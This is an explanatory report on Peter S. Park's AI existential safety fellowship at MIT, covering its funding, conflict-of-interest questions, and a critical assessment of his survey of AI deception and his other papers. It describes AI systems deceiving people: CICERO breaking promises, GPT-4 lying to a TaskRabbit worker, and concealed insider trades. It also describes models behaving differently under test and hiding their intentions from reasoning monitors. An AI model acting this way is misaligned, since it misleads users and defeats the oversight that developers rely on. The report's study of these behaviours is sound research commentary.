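# Peter S. Park's Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship at MIT

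## What was the fellowship, and who paid for it?

The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety is a grant for early-career researchers who study how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity and how to prevent one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and makes grants, chose its first postdoctoral fellow in 2022 and one more, Peter S. Park, in 2023. Park went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to work with the physicist Max Tegmark, who is also FLI's president. Park's work as a fellow includes a survey of deception by AI systems, published in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. Park also co-founded StakeOut.AI, a short-lived advocacy nonprofit.

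Park earned a bachelor's degree at Princeton in 2017 and a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard in 2023. In its profile *Dr. Peter S. Park*, the Future of Life Institute describes him as a "mathematician and cognitive scientist" who asks whether people will regret handing their decisions to highly autonomous AI systems, a choice they may be unable to reverse. To answer this, he uses studies of current AI systems, evidence from evolution and history, and mathematical models of a future led by AI.

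Park studied how people and AI systems interact, but he joined Tegmark's group, which mostly studies how the systems work internally. Tegmark has described the group's aim as replacing "black-box" neural networks, whose inner workings nobody can read, with systems that people can understand, using methods from physics and information theory. His reason is that a superintelligence deserves trust only if someone can prove that it is beneficial.

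### Buterin's gift

FLI was founded in 2014 and was small for its first seven years. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax data, shows contributions of $481,825 in 2020 and $670,530,459 in 2021. Nearly all of the 2021 total came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave FLI a very large holding of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. *ai apocalypse* (2024) reports that FLI's communications director, Ben Cumming, put the final value of the gift at $665.8 million.

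Most of the money soon left FLI's own books. In 2022 FLI gave $372.7 million to other charitable organizations and lost $150.8 million on investments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, and its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. An FLI spokesperson explained that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity: the donor pays in, later recommends grants, and the charity sends the cheques.)

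The fellowship is named after Buterin, but by the time FLI chose Park, most of Buterin's money was held outside FLI, and a grant that FLI decided on may not appear in FLI's own tax return. The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that a related nonprofit, the Lightcone Foundation, supplied $45.2 million of FLI's $45.4 million in income that year. FLI says that funds that work as an endowment cover the gap between its fundraising and its spending, so Lightcone probably holds a good part of what remains of Buterin's gift.

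The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its *Finances* page that Buterin attached no conditions and has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". FLI's tax returns don't list him in any position either.

### What the call offered

Chen and Jin, two fellows from the 2022 class, posted the terms for the 2023 class on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Postdoctoral applications closed on 2 January 2023, for appointments starting that fall. A fellow at a university in the US, the UK or Canada would get an annual stipend of $80,000 and a fund of up to $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. FLI adjusted the amount for universities in other countries.

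The passage that Chen and Jin quoted does not give the fellowship's length, but the calls before and after it do. Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, announced funding for three years, "subject to annual renewals based on satisfactory progress reports", and mmfli, a forum account that advertised the round closing in January 2024, used the same words. The round between them is unlikely to have differed, so Park's fellowship very likely ran for up to three years, subject to renewal each year.

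Applicants in that round may also have needed a written commitment from a mentor, but this is less certain. An undated listing, Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute*, has applicants find a mentor at the host institution, typically a professor, "who commits in writing" to support them. The University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, a notice for the January 2026 round, also requires a mentor. If the rule already applied in 2023, Tegmark presumably signed the commitment.

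Three years of stipend come to $240,000. The call uses "annual" for the stipend but not for the research fund, which most plainly means the fund was a single sum of $10,000 and the whole fellowship was worth at most $250,000. If FLI provided the fund every year, the maximum would be $270,000. Both maximums are calculated from the advertised terms, and the amount Park received depended on renewals and his actual research expenses.

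### What counted as eligible research

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reserves the fellowship for "AI existential safety research". It defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for instance by causing human extinction. According to FLI's page *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, eligible research includes analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, and of which research could make it less likely. Technical work is also eligible if it could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. FLI's examples of technical work include methods for checking how a system would behave in unfamiliar situations, defences against cyberattack, and ways of giving AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their human overseers or accumulating resources.

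Research on preventing self-driving car collisions or removing racial bias from software that predicts reoffending does not automatically qualify. FLI calls such work valuable but beyond the fellowship's scope. Making AI systems more capable in general does not qualify either. Any of this work can qualify, however, if the applicant shows that it belongs to a coherent plan for minimizing existential risk.

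Park's proposed questions fit easily within the analytical half of the definition, and FLI gives deception of overseers as one example of a danger worth studying. The definition doesn't require fellows to build or train anything.

### How FLI chose the fellows

FLI received almost 100 applications for the 2022 class, and an outside panel of 25 academics picked eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher, Nisan Stiennon of the University of California, Berkeley, as Jones reported. That total combines applications to both branches of the program, so it can't be used to calculate the acceptance rate for postdoctoral applicants.

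Less information is public for 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2023* lists Park as the only postdoctoral researcher in a class of four, alongside the PhD students Kayo Yin, Caspar Oesterheld and Yawen Duan. It doesn't give the number of applications or describe the reviewers. FLI may well have used an outside panel again. Whether the panel was external matters more for Park than for the PhD fellows because of who Park's adviser was.

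### Following the money

Park and four co-authors credited the MIT Department of Physics and the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) with funding Park's part of their survey on AI deception. They did not list the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as a funder, but FLI describes the Buterin Fellowships as a partnership with BAIF, so the funding note is at least compatible with the fellowship.

Tegmark runs BAIF. Cause IQ's *Beneficial Ai Foundation*, drawing on the foundation's first tax return, lists him as president in 2022, when BAIF had no income and spent $821. The US tax authority recognized it as a charity in March 2023, according to PlainCharity's *Beneficial AI Foundation*, two months after applications for Park's class closed. Grantable, a database built on tax filings, lists Tegmark as president and treasurer in 2023 and 2024. It shows income of $1,865,000 and spending of $644,009 in 2023,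 followed by income of $125,000 and spending of $670,550 in 2024. Either year's spending could easily have included a postdoctoral stipend.

The available tax data do not show a grant from BAIF to MIT. Grantable, a database of funders, reports two BAIF grants in 2024, totaling about $360,000. Impala, another such database, lists two recipients, the University of California at Berkeley and the Good Ventures Foundation.

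This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a list of grants would omit a salary or a research contract. BAIF spent about $310,000 in 2024 on things other than grants, and it hires researchers itself. Helia advertised a BAIF job, remote or in the MIT area, for a scientist to work with Tegmark on formal verification (mathematically proving that a program does what its designers intend). BAIF could have paid Park directly, or paid MIT through something other than a grant.

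MIT does not appear among the grants FLI itemized for 2023 or the ten recipients that Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* lists for 2024. These records do not settle who paid for the fellowship, because FLI labelled its 2023 figures as amounts "recommended", a term used for donor-advised funds, and a payment from such a fund would appear in another charity's accounts.

Most likely, FLI selected Park, while BAIF and Tegmark's department at MIT paid for the fellowship. Given the partnership, some of BAIF's money could plausibly have come from Buterin's gift, but none of these filings traces it. FLI's auditors classed BAIF as a related organization, and at the end of 2025 BAIF owed FLI $163,034 for payroll and other costs that FLI had covered for it.

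### Tegmark's several roles

Tegmark therefore led the organization that awarded the fellowship, led one of the two bodies that Park credited with funding it, and supervised the person who held it. His FLI presidency was a working role. Civic Intelligence's *Max Tegmark* lists 33 hours a week at FLI in 2023 and one at BAIF, though it groups tax returns by officers' names and could in principle mix up people who share a name.

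The current version of the Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) took effect on 24 February 2024, after Park's award. It lists decisions about transactions with an insider's employer among the most frequent sources of conflict, and it treats even the appearance of a competing interest as a potential conflict. The insider must disclose the facts and may offer a view, but must then leave the room while the others discuss and vote. These provisions would cover a grant from FLI to MIT. The partnership with BAIF would be treated less strictly, because under the same policy a joint project with another organization where an insider holds a post does not by itself create a conflict.

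The policy was adopted after Park was chosen, but it would have covered any yearly renewal that FLI's board or a committee decided after February 2024. It requires minutes recording who disclosed an interest and who voted, but does not require FLI to publish them. FLI's statement on independence deals mainly with donors and AI companies and does not address officers who supervise fellows.

None of this shows that Tegmark steered the award to Park. When a fellowship asks applicants to find their own mentors, sometimes one will choose someone close to the funder, especially in a field this small, and Park's qualifications matched the advertised terms. Still, Tegmark's group gained a researcher through a program run by two nonprofits he headed. An outside panel like the one in 2022, with Tegmark recusing himself, would resolve most of the concern about a conflict of interest. It is unclear from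 FLI's 2023 annual report whether this happened.

### The employment pledge and the 2026 pause

FLI later began requiring anyone who accepts a Buterin Fellowship to acknowledge its view that moving to a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and is not pushing for strong binding regulation, is "a net negative for humanity". FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. A fellow who takes a job at such a company within two years of finishing must donate half of their gross pay every month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity that both the fellow and FLI accept. FLI asks the same of its PhD fellows.

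The pledge is undated. FLI probably introduced it after late 2023, because it is missing from both the terms that Chen and Jin quoted for Park's class and the call that mmfli posted for the next one. Each new fellow confirms the pledge when accepting an award, so it apparently did not bind the 2023 class unless FLI asked existing fellows to sign later.

FLI justifies the pledge by saying it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A researcher who hopes for a job at a large AI company has a reason to be less critical of it, and halving the reward weakens that reason. But the pledge expressly covers jobs on safety teams, so a fellow who thinks the most useful safety work happens inside the companies, where the strongest models are, would lose a lot of money by acting on that belief. The two-year limit also applies only to when the job begins, and no clause sets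 an end date for the donations. These terms may lead some good candidates to apply elsewhere.

The condition does not currently apply to any new applicants. The latest postdoctoral round closed on 5 January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute then announced that it would take no fellowship applications in fall 2026 while it reassesses the program's direction. It gave no date for reopening applications.

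A full three-year term starting in fall 2023 would have ended in fall 2026. FLI's profile of Park lists MIT and the class of 2023 but gives no end date or later post.

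## What does the survey on AI deception show, and has it held up?

The survey began as a challenge to Meta's 2022 claim that CICERO, its AI system for playing the board game Diplomacy, was "largely honest and helpful" to the people it played with. Diplomacy is a game of conquest for seven players, who make alliances in private messages and usually have to break them to win. Park told Courthouse News that it seemed "very suspicious" for a system to reach the top 10% of human players in such a game and still be honest.

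Park conceived the critique and worked on it with Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks, who supplied resources through the Center for AI Safety, then suggested expanding it into a survey, and Simon Goldstein and Aidan O'Gara joined. Park and Goldstein led the writing equally, O'Gara contributed substantially, and Chen led the fact-finding on CICERO. *AI Deception* came out as a preprint in 2023, nine months before the version in *Patterns*. The preprint covers more than a dozen AI systems that, in the authors' view, had learned to deceive.

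### Deception without intentions

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically giving others false beliefs because this serves some outcome other than the truth. The word usually implies that the deceiver wants the listener to believe something and knows that it is false. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems know or want anything, and Park and colleagues did not want work on the dangers to wait for an answer, so they ask only about behavior. They count it as deception if a system regularly leaves people with false beliefs and the pattern makes sense as a way of getting what training rewarded, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. Most people would call the same behavior deception in a human.

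Accidental errors, such as a chatbot making up a court case, don't count as AI deception. Neither do deepfakes, because a person is doing the deceiving.

In an appendix, Park and his co-authors argue that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals. They draw on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of its role in producing behavior, whatever the system is made of. If "CICERO is trying to win" explains CICERO's messages better than any other account, a functionalist has some reason to take it literally. The survey doesn't depend on this argument. They add that a language model that only plays roles can still slip into a deceptive one unexpectedly, and that this can do the same harm.

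### The case against CICERO

Meta had trained CICERO on a "truthful" selection of its game data and designed it to send messages that matched the moves it planned. Park and his coauthors checked whether this had worked by reading the game logs that Meta released. Their best example comes from a game in which CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England, a human player, that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and his coauthors also found that CICERO agreed to a demilitarized zone with England and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that the two of them attack England.

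Two more examples came from Twitter. Haydn Belfield had posted about a game in which CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's developers, had posted about CICERO going offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

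These examples do not all contradict Meta. Mike Lewis, another of the developers, had claimed that CICERO never intentionally backstabs, because "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". CICERO may have meant to keep the demilitarized zone and the pact with Russia when it agreed to them, and breaking them later would be consistent with Lewis's claim. The promise to England is harder to excuse, because CICERO made it after planning the invasion. A defender would have to argue that CICERO gave up the plan and then returned to it. The girlfriend is plainly made up. The authors suggest that mentioning her may have helped CICERO win trust, but the reply looks more like a stock excuse copied from human players.

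Ahmed (2024), in *AI systems are already deceiving us*, a report for the news agency AFP, noted that Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions. Meta replied that CICERO was "purely a research project", trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products. The reply did not explain why Meta had called CICERO honest.

### How often CICERO broke its word

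A few exchanges picked from the logs are enough to show that CICERO could deceive people, but not how often it did so or whether it was more deceptive than a human player. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played against CICERO, which took all the other seats and won 20 of the games. The researchers then used software to compare the moves players promised with the moves they made.

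CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, while humans broke one in 1.2% of their messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet the human players suspected lies in 14.4% of CICERO's messages and 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions are poor evidence of lying, since they correctly spotted only five lies in 2,276 messages between humans.

Only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it missed almost three in ten of the real ones. It compared individual moves with individual messages, so it missed a false offer of alliance and could easily have missed a trick spread over several messages, like the one on England. The rates are therefore rough, but they are still better evidence than a handful of examples, and they don't fit the survey's description of CICERO as an "expert liar".

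Lying also probably didn't win CICERO many games. In a summary of the survey for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, Park, Goldstein and colleagues wrote that deception helped CICERO win the game against England with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But CICERO was playing France, the easiest country to win with. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play each other 180 times, playing France instead of a middling country added 2.8 supply centers (the territories that decide the game). The most useful form of communication added 0.2, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

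### Bluffs, tests and a burglar

Several of the survey's other cases also come from games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, learned to send troops as a distraction. Pluribus, a poker system from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed professionals into folding. The authors mistakenly call Pluribus the first AI system to reach superhuman level in "heads-up" poker. Heads-up poker has two players, and Pluribus became known for six-player poker, as the titles of the authors' own references show. The error doesn't affect the point about bluffing.

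Other systems fooled the people who were testing or training them. In a simulated evolution experiment, the experimenter measured how fast digital organisms copied themselves in a test environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to play dead during the test and copy themselves quickly the rest of the time. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding the attempts that human reviewers preferred. The reviewers watched through one camera, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. Both processes rewarded whatever passed the check, so neither result required any awareness of an observer.

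The best-known case involves GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Alignment Research Center, which was testing the model for dangerous abilities, told it to hire a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. A worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit jokingly asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. A human evaluator had given it hints several times when it got stuck, but according to Park and colleagues, nobody suggested lying. This is good evidence that a language model could deceive a real person to finish a task, but it is only one conversation.

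The survey's most striking result comes from *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, in which Hagendorff (2023) asked models to imagine a burglar who wants the more valuable of two items and asks which room it is in. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 98.33% of 240 versions of the story. Park and colleagues describe this as lying to protect the model's "self-interest", but the prompt had told the model that it wanted to prevent the theft. When Hagendorff removed the burglar and the motive, GPT-4 misdirected the visitor in only one of 240 cases (0.42%). The 98.33% result therefore shows that GPT-4 could work out how to mislead someone, but provides very little evidence about whether it tended to.

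Even the ability to deceive was limited in 2023. If the burglar already expects a trick, the way to mislead him is to name the right room, and GPT-4 did that only 11.67% of the time. The rate rose to 70% when Hagendorff asked it to reason step by step.

Hagendorff also remarked that real cases of AI deception were "extremely sparse" and that the literature often returned to three anecdotes about the robot hand, the Diplomacy player and the CAPTCHA. All three are in the survey and are its most vivid evidence. The survey also cites broader tests, such as MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which AI agents often lied to reach their goals.

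### One word for several things

The survey also covers habits of language models that don't involve planning to deceive, including sycophancy and imitation. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one experiment, researchers gave models a short biography of a user and then a political question. The models tended to voice the opinion that such a person would probably hold, such as support for gun control if the user was a Democrat, and larger models did this more. Imitation means repeating common errors from the training text, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

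Unfaithful reasoning is an explanation that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers gave models pairs of crime stories that differed only in the race and gender of the characters. The models' guesses about the culprit varied with race and gender, but their explanations cited other details.

When the survey appeared in *Patterns*, the main question was whether the behavior it described should be called "deception". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh objected to words like "sycophancy" and "betrayal", arguing that AI systems have no concept of deceiving and just optimize with whatever options they have. He added that players know bluffing is part of poker and backstabbing is part of Diplomacy. This is a fair reply to the poker and StarCraft examples.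 It is weaker for CICERO, because Meta had not told CICERO's opponents beforehand that a machine was playing, and the TaskRabbit worker was not playing a game.

Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London thought Park and his coauthors had overlooked the people who build AI systems. An AI system trained to win at Diplomacy does what its designers built it to do, and he asked whether the system was more deceptive than the company that said it wouldn't lie. This criticism is a little unfair, because Park and his coauthors accuse Meta of getting a falsehood published in *Science* and ask whether it should have chosen a cooperative game instead. But he is right that a definition based only on a system's behavior makes it easy to forget who set the goal.

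Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds defended the definition. He thought the survey was careful not to attribute human qualities to machines and argued convincingly that AI systems can behave deceptively by that definition. He found this unsurprising, given how much deception there is in the books and plays that language models learn from.

Cohn's defense works for the definition, but some of the examples still fit it badly. An opinion about gun control isn't a false belief, although a user may wrongly assume that the model would give everyone the same opinion. Imitation is the hardest case, because the survey itself calls a model truthful when its outputs are true and honest when they match its internal representations. A model that has absorbed the myth about knuckles and repeats it is honest in this sense, but the survey still classes it as deceptive.

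The authors expected this objection. They reply that deception is varied, that all these behaviors carry connected risks, and that the same remedies apply. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, partly agrees, accepting that the broad definition can be useful for classifying risks but finding it too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood. This seems right. Sycophancy can still count as deception, since what the model tells people depends on who is listening. Simple imitation would be better described as error, and it should not count as evidence that models scheme.

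### Three classes of risk

Park and colleagues sort the dangers into malicious use, structural effects and loss of control. Malicious use includes using AI for fraud, election tampering or recruiting terrorists. Structural effects are slower changes in society. Sycophantic and imitative models could entrench misconceptions, deepen political divisions and get people used to deferring to machines. AI advisers built on systems like CICERO could make business and politics more dishonest. Loss of control covers AI systems that behave well in safety tests so that developers release them, or that use deception to gain power.

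Park and his co-authors present fraud as a current danger, but their examples include cloned voices and sexual deepfakes, although they excluded deepfakes from their subject at the start. Scammers can use software that hasn't learned to deceive anyone. The argument about loss of control fits the survey's definition of deception well, but in 2023 the main evidence of a system cheating a safety test was the digital organisms that played dead. In the same Science Media Centre roundup, Rovatsos called the long-term discussion "highly speculative". He doubted that deception would lead to a loss of control if developers designed their systems rigorously enough, but said that they currently don't.

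### Lie detectors for AI

The survey's main technical proposal relies on the distinction between truthfulness and honesty. Anyone who knows the facts can check whether a model's answer is true, but checking whether it is honest requires looking inside the model. A language model represents each sentence as long lists of numbers, and several teams have looked for patterns in those numbers that separate sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. A "lie detector" based on these patterns would flag the model when it asserts a sentence that it represents as false.

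Researchers can also use such a pattern to change what a model says. When Andy Zou and colleagues added it to a model's internal state, the model gave a true answer about the world's highest mountain even though the prompt asked for a lie. When they subtracted it, the model placed the mountain in the United States even though the prompt asked for a fact.

Park and colleagues would rather fund work on honesty than on truthfulness alone. A model with more accurate information about the world, including what people believe, gives truer answers but could also deceive more skillfully. They see a similar danger in testing models for contradictions, because training models to pass such tests might only make their lies more consistent.

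Park and his coauthors were too optimistic about how far lie detectors had come. Two philosophers had questioned the reliability of the early methods, and Park and his coauthors wrote that Zou's team had resolved the problem. Three years later, Shkolnikov still makes the basic objection that steering a model toward falsehood proves researchers can control the falsehood but leaves open whether the model ever favors a false answer because it would mislead someone. He also cites Cooney, Africa and Irving, who argue that a proper test of a lie detector needs models that demonstrably hold information contrary to what they say. No detector of this kind would catch a model that repeats a myth it has absorbed, so the claim that one set of remedies covers every case in the survey is doubtful.

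### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Research on deceptive AI grew quickly after the survey, and so did doubts about how that research was done. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers in those projects wrote down the most impressive signs their chimpanzees made. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of AI "scheming", including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and unwarranted claims about what models want. They conclude that the evidence does not support strong claims either way.

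Much of the survey has the same weakness. Its examples from CICERO's games had no comparison group, and when Wongkamjan and colleagues supplied one, CICERO deceived less than the humans did. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), nonetheless goes further than Park did. It takes its definition of deception from the study of animal signals and says that sufficiently capable AI systems with an incentive to deceive "inevitably" do so when outside conditions trigger it, though the experiments do not show that deception is inevitable.

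In one of the most discussed of these experiments, GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio and received an insider tip and messages pressuring it to perform. It sometimes traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. This outcome alone proves little, though it looks like strong support for the survey's claim that language models deceive strategically. Shkolnikov points out that the prompt supplied both the role and the pressure, and describes a hypothetical program in which one coin flip determines whether it trades illegally and another determines whether it admits it. A quarter of the time, the program will trade illegally and deny it, with no deceptive mechanism.

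His remedy is a control condition. If a model falsely denies trades it made but does not falsely confess to trades it never made, the advantage of misleading someone is probably affecting its answers. In his own tests on two families of open models, some behavior that looked deceptive turned out not to depend on that advantage. In other tests, what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for a deceptive answer. So there is now better evidence of strategic deception in language models than the CAPTCHA story, though it supports a narrower claim.

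The warning about safety tests has also gained support. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were highly sensitive to the difference between test conversations and real ones, and at least one report of a model that seemed to shape its answers to influence its own training. These cases are much closer to what Park and his co-authors feared than simulated organisms are, though the same critics would like better controls.

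Of the survey's findings, unfaithful reasoning has held up best. In later experiments that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint often changed the answer, but the models mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. This omission need not be an attempt to deceive, and some researchers dispute that written reasoning shows a model's thinking at all.

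Summerfield and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers monitored models' written reasoning to stop them from cheating on tasks. The models apparently learned to "obfuscate", or keep their intentions out of what they wrote. This supports the survey's warning about unfaithful explanations, but it counts against one of its suggestions for detecting deception. Park and his co-authors had pointed out that GPT-4 openly reasoned about the need to lie to the TaskRabbit worker, so an observer could read its intent directly. That evidence may disappear if models learn to obfuscate when developers monitor their reasoning.

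## What other research did Park publish as a fellow?

Besides the survey, four papers clearly belong to Park's fellowship: a mathematical model of political conflict over AI, written with Tegmark, and three studies of how well language models predict events. According to The Conversation's profile of Park, his post in Tegmark's group began in 2023, and all four papers came out between October 2023 and November 2024 with MIT as his affiliation. The funding notes in the two October 2023 papers credit the MIT Department of Physics with funding him but don't mention FLI, so those two are included mainly because of their dates and his affiliation.

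Two more papers are harder to attribute to the fellowship. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) lists Park at MIT, but the same nine authors had already circulated a version in 2023. Park also co-authored *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, which appeared in August 2023, around the time the fellowship began. In that study, which is only loosely connected to existential safety, phishing emails written by GPT alone were convincing but worked less well than emails people wrote using a specialized set of rules. Combining GPT with the rules worked at least as well as the human method and took much less time.

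*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) lists Park's affiliation as MIT, but the preprint dates from February 2023, months before his fellowship began, so the paper belongs with his Harvard work.

### A model of who unites against AI

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) ask why people have not done more to resist being replaced by AI. They expect that people who become economically useless will eventually lose their political bargaining power too. Artists, actors and writers are already losing work, and others, such as lawyers, may lose theirs later. Park and Tegmark argue that the later victims underestimate the threat, wait to see what happens, and leave the current victims to fight alone.

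In their model, a "pro-human movement" wants to limit AI to uses that help people rather than replace them, and an "AI replacement movement" wants to prevent such limits. The pro-human movement has *m* parts and the AI replacement movement has *n*. They fight a series of battles, which could be lawsuits, strikes or votes. The pro-human movement wins overall once its victories outnumber its defeats by *n*, and loses once its defeats outnumber its victories by *m*.

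Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and a part's chance of winning a battle is proportional to its strength. If the AI replacement movement has *s* times the total strength of its opponent, the pro-human movement's chance of winning overall is

q(m) = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)), where x = sm/n.

(If x is exactly 1, the chance is m/(m+n).) In this formula, splitting up makes each part weaker but lets the movement survive more defeats. Park and Tegmark prove that against a strong enough opponent, the weakening outweighs the benefit, so the movement does best by not splitting.

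The members of the pro-human movement then vote on whether to merge from m₀ parts into a smaller number, m₁. Merging costs each member *c* immediately. If the movement wins, each member gains *b* in every future period, and members discount the future at a rate *r*. The merger needs unanimous support, and a member will veto it if

[1/(eʳ − 1)] × (b/c) × [q(m₁) − q(m₀)] < 1.

The first factor measures how much the member cares about the future, the second compares the yearly benefit with the cost, and the third measures how much merging improves the odds of winning.

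### A worked example

Suppose both movements have two parts and the AI replacement movement is twice as strong. If the pro-human movement stays divided, x is 2 and the movement's chance of winning is 3/15, or 20%. If it unites, x is 1 and its chance rises by about 13 percentage points, to one in three.

Suppose a member would pay $10,000 to unite and gain $5,000 a year from victory. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that income is worth $100,000 today. A 13-point increase in the chance of getting it is worth about $13,300, which is more than the cost, so the member votes to unite. The left-hand side of the condition is 1.33.

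Park and Tegmark name five attitudes that would change this vote. The table applies each one to the same member. The formula is theirs, but the amounts are invented for this report.

| Attitude | What changes | Left-hand side | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | Nothing | 1.33 | Unite |
| Myopic | Discounts the future at 20% a year | 0.33 | Veto |
| Naive | Expects to gain only $2,500 a year | 0.67 | Veto |
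| Defeatist | Believes the opponent is 20 times as strong | 0.07 | Veto |
| Complacent | Believes the opponent has a tenth of the strength | −0.40 | Veto |
| Collaborationist | Expects victory to cost $5,000 a year | −1.33 | Veto |

The complacent member's result is a little surprising. Park and Tegmark explain complacency by saying that victory looks nearly certain either way, so uniting seems to add almost nothing. In this example uniting seems to do harm, because against a weak opponent it is more useful to be able to survive an extra defeat. (Park and Tegmark also state the effect of myopia backwards at first, but their equations and the rest of that passage are right.)

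The model's predictions depend on its assumptions, some of which are doubtful. Under the unanimity rule, nobody can benefit from unity without contributing to it, so the model excludes free-riding, which is probably the most familiar reason real movements struggle to organize. The rule also makes staying divided an equilibrium in every case, even when all members would be better off united, because one member's yes changes nothing if everyone else votes no. The condition shows when unity can hold, but doesn't explain how a divided movement would unite.

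The model also has no separate payoffs for people harmed now and people harmed later. Every member's benefits start in the period after the vote. The model can represent a lawyer who expects to lose work in ten years only as someone with a smaller *b* or a higher *r*, although that lawyer may be neither naive nor short-sighted.

### What the historical cases can show

Park and Tegmark say that history offers "preliminary corroboration" of their predictions. Their military examples are Napoleon's first Italian campaign, the First Balkan War and Operation Compass, in which 36,000 British troops defeated 150,000 Italians in Libya and Egypt. In each case the losing side had split its forces or let the enemy separate them. These examples illustrate the battle half of the model, but distance and generalship divided those armies, and nobody voted on whether to unite. Park and Tegmark also chose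 cases in which the divided side lost, and a test would also need cases in which it won.

The corporate examples come closer. Packaging companies created Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements presented waste as a problem of individual littering. The plastics industry promoted recycling even though scientists it had commissioned warned as early as 1973 that sorting plastic was "infeasible". Park and Tegmark argue that both campaigns split environmentalists between cleaning up now and reducing waste at the source. That is plausible, but they don't measure how divided the movement became or show that it would otherwise have won.

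They also match quotations from people in the AI industry to the five attitudes. For instance, they put Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars under complacency. They acknowledge that such remarks don't prove an intent to divide anyone. The quotations also don't show that listeners changed their minds.

The most relevant success story Park and Tegmark cite is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. The writers won protections against AI after 146 days, which Park and Tegmark attribute partly to the writers' sense of urgency. But AI already threatened both the writers and the actors who were striking alongside them, so the strike provides little evidence about whether future victims will help current ones. To test this properly, researchers would ask people in many occupations how they see the threat and then record who gives money or joins a strike.

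The paper is only indirectly connected to FLI's definition of existential safety research. A permanent loss of human power would count as an existential catastrophe, but Park and Tegmark mostly assume that job losses would lead to one. Their model is about political organizing and would work equally well for other conflicts. The paper was also close to Park's campaigning, and he discussed it alongside his advocacy group's work in a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (1)*.

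### GPT-4 enters a forecasting tournament

The forecasting studies have much better data, because a model cannot have memorized the answers to questions about the future during training. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that attracted 843 people. They used the tournament's 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India would land a rover on the Moon. They compared GPT-4's forecast on each question with the median human forecast at the end of the same day, when typically 37 people had answered.

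They scored accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. GPT-4 scored 0.20, which was not significantly better than answering 50% every time. The human crowd scored 0.07 and was closer to the truth than GPT-4 on 18 of the 23 questions.

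The main weakness is that there were only 23 questions, enough to show that the crowd was better but too few to distinguish modest forecasting skill from none. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because it had no news from after its training, only the background text that Metaculus supplied with each question. It was also a single forecaster compared with a crowd, whose members' errors partly cancel out.

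### Twelve models against 925 people

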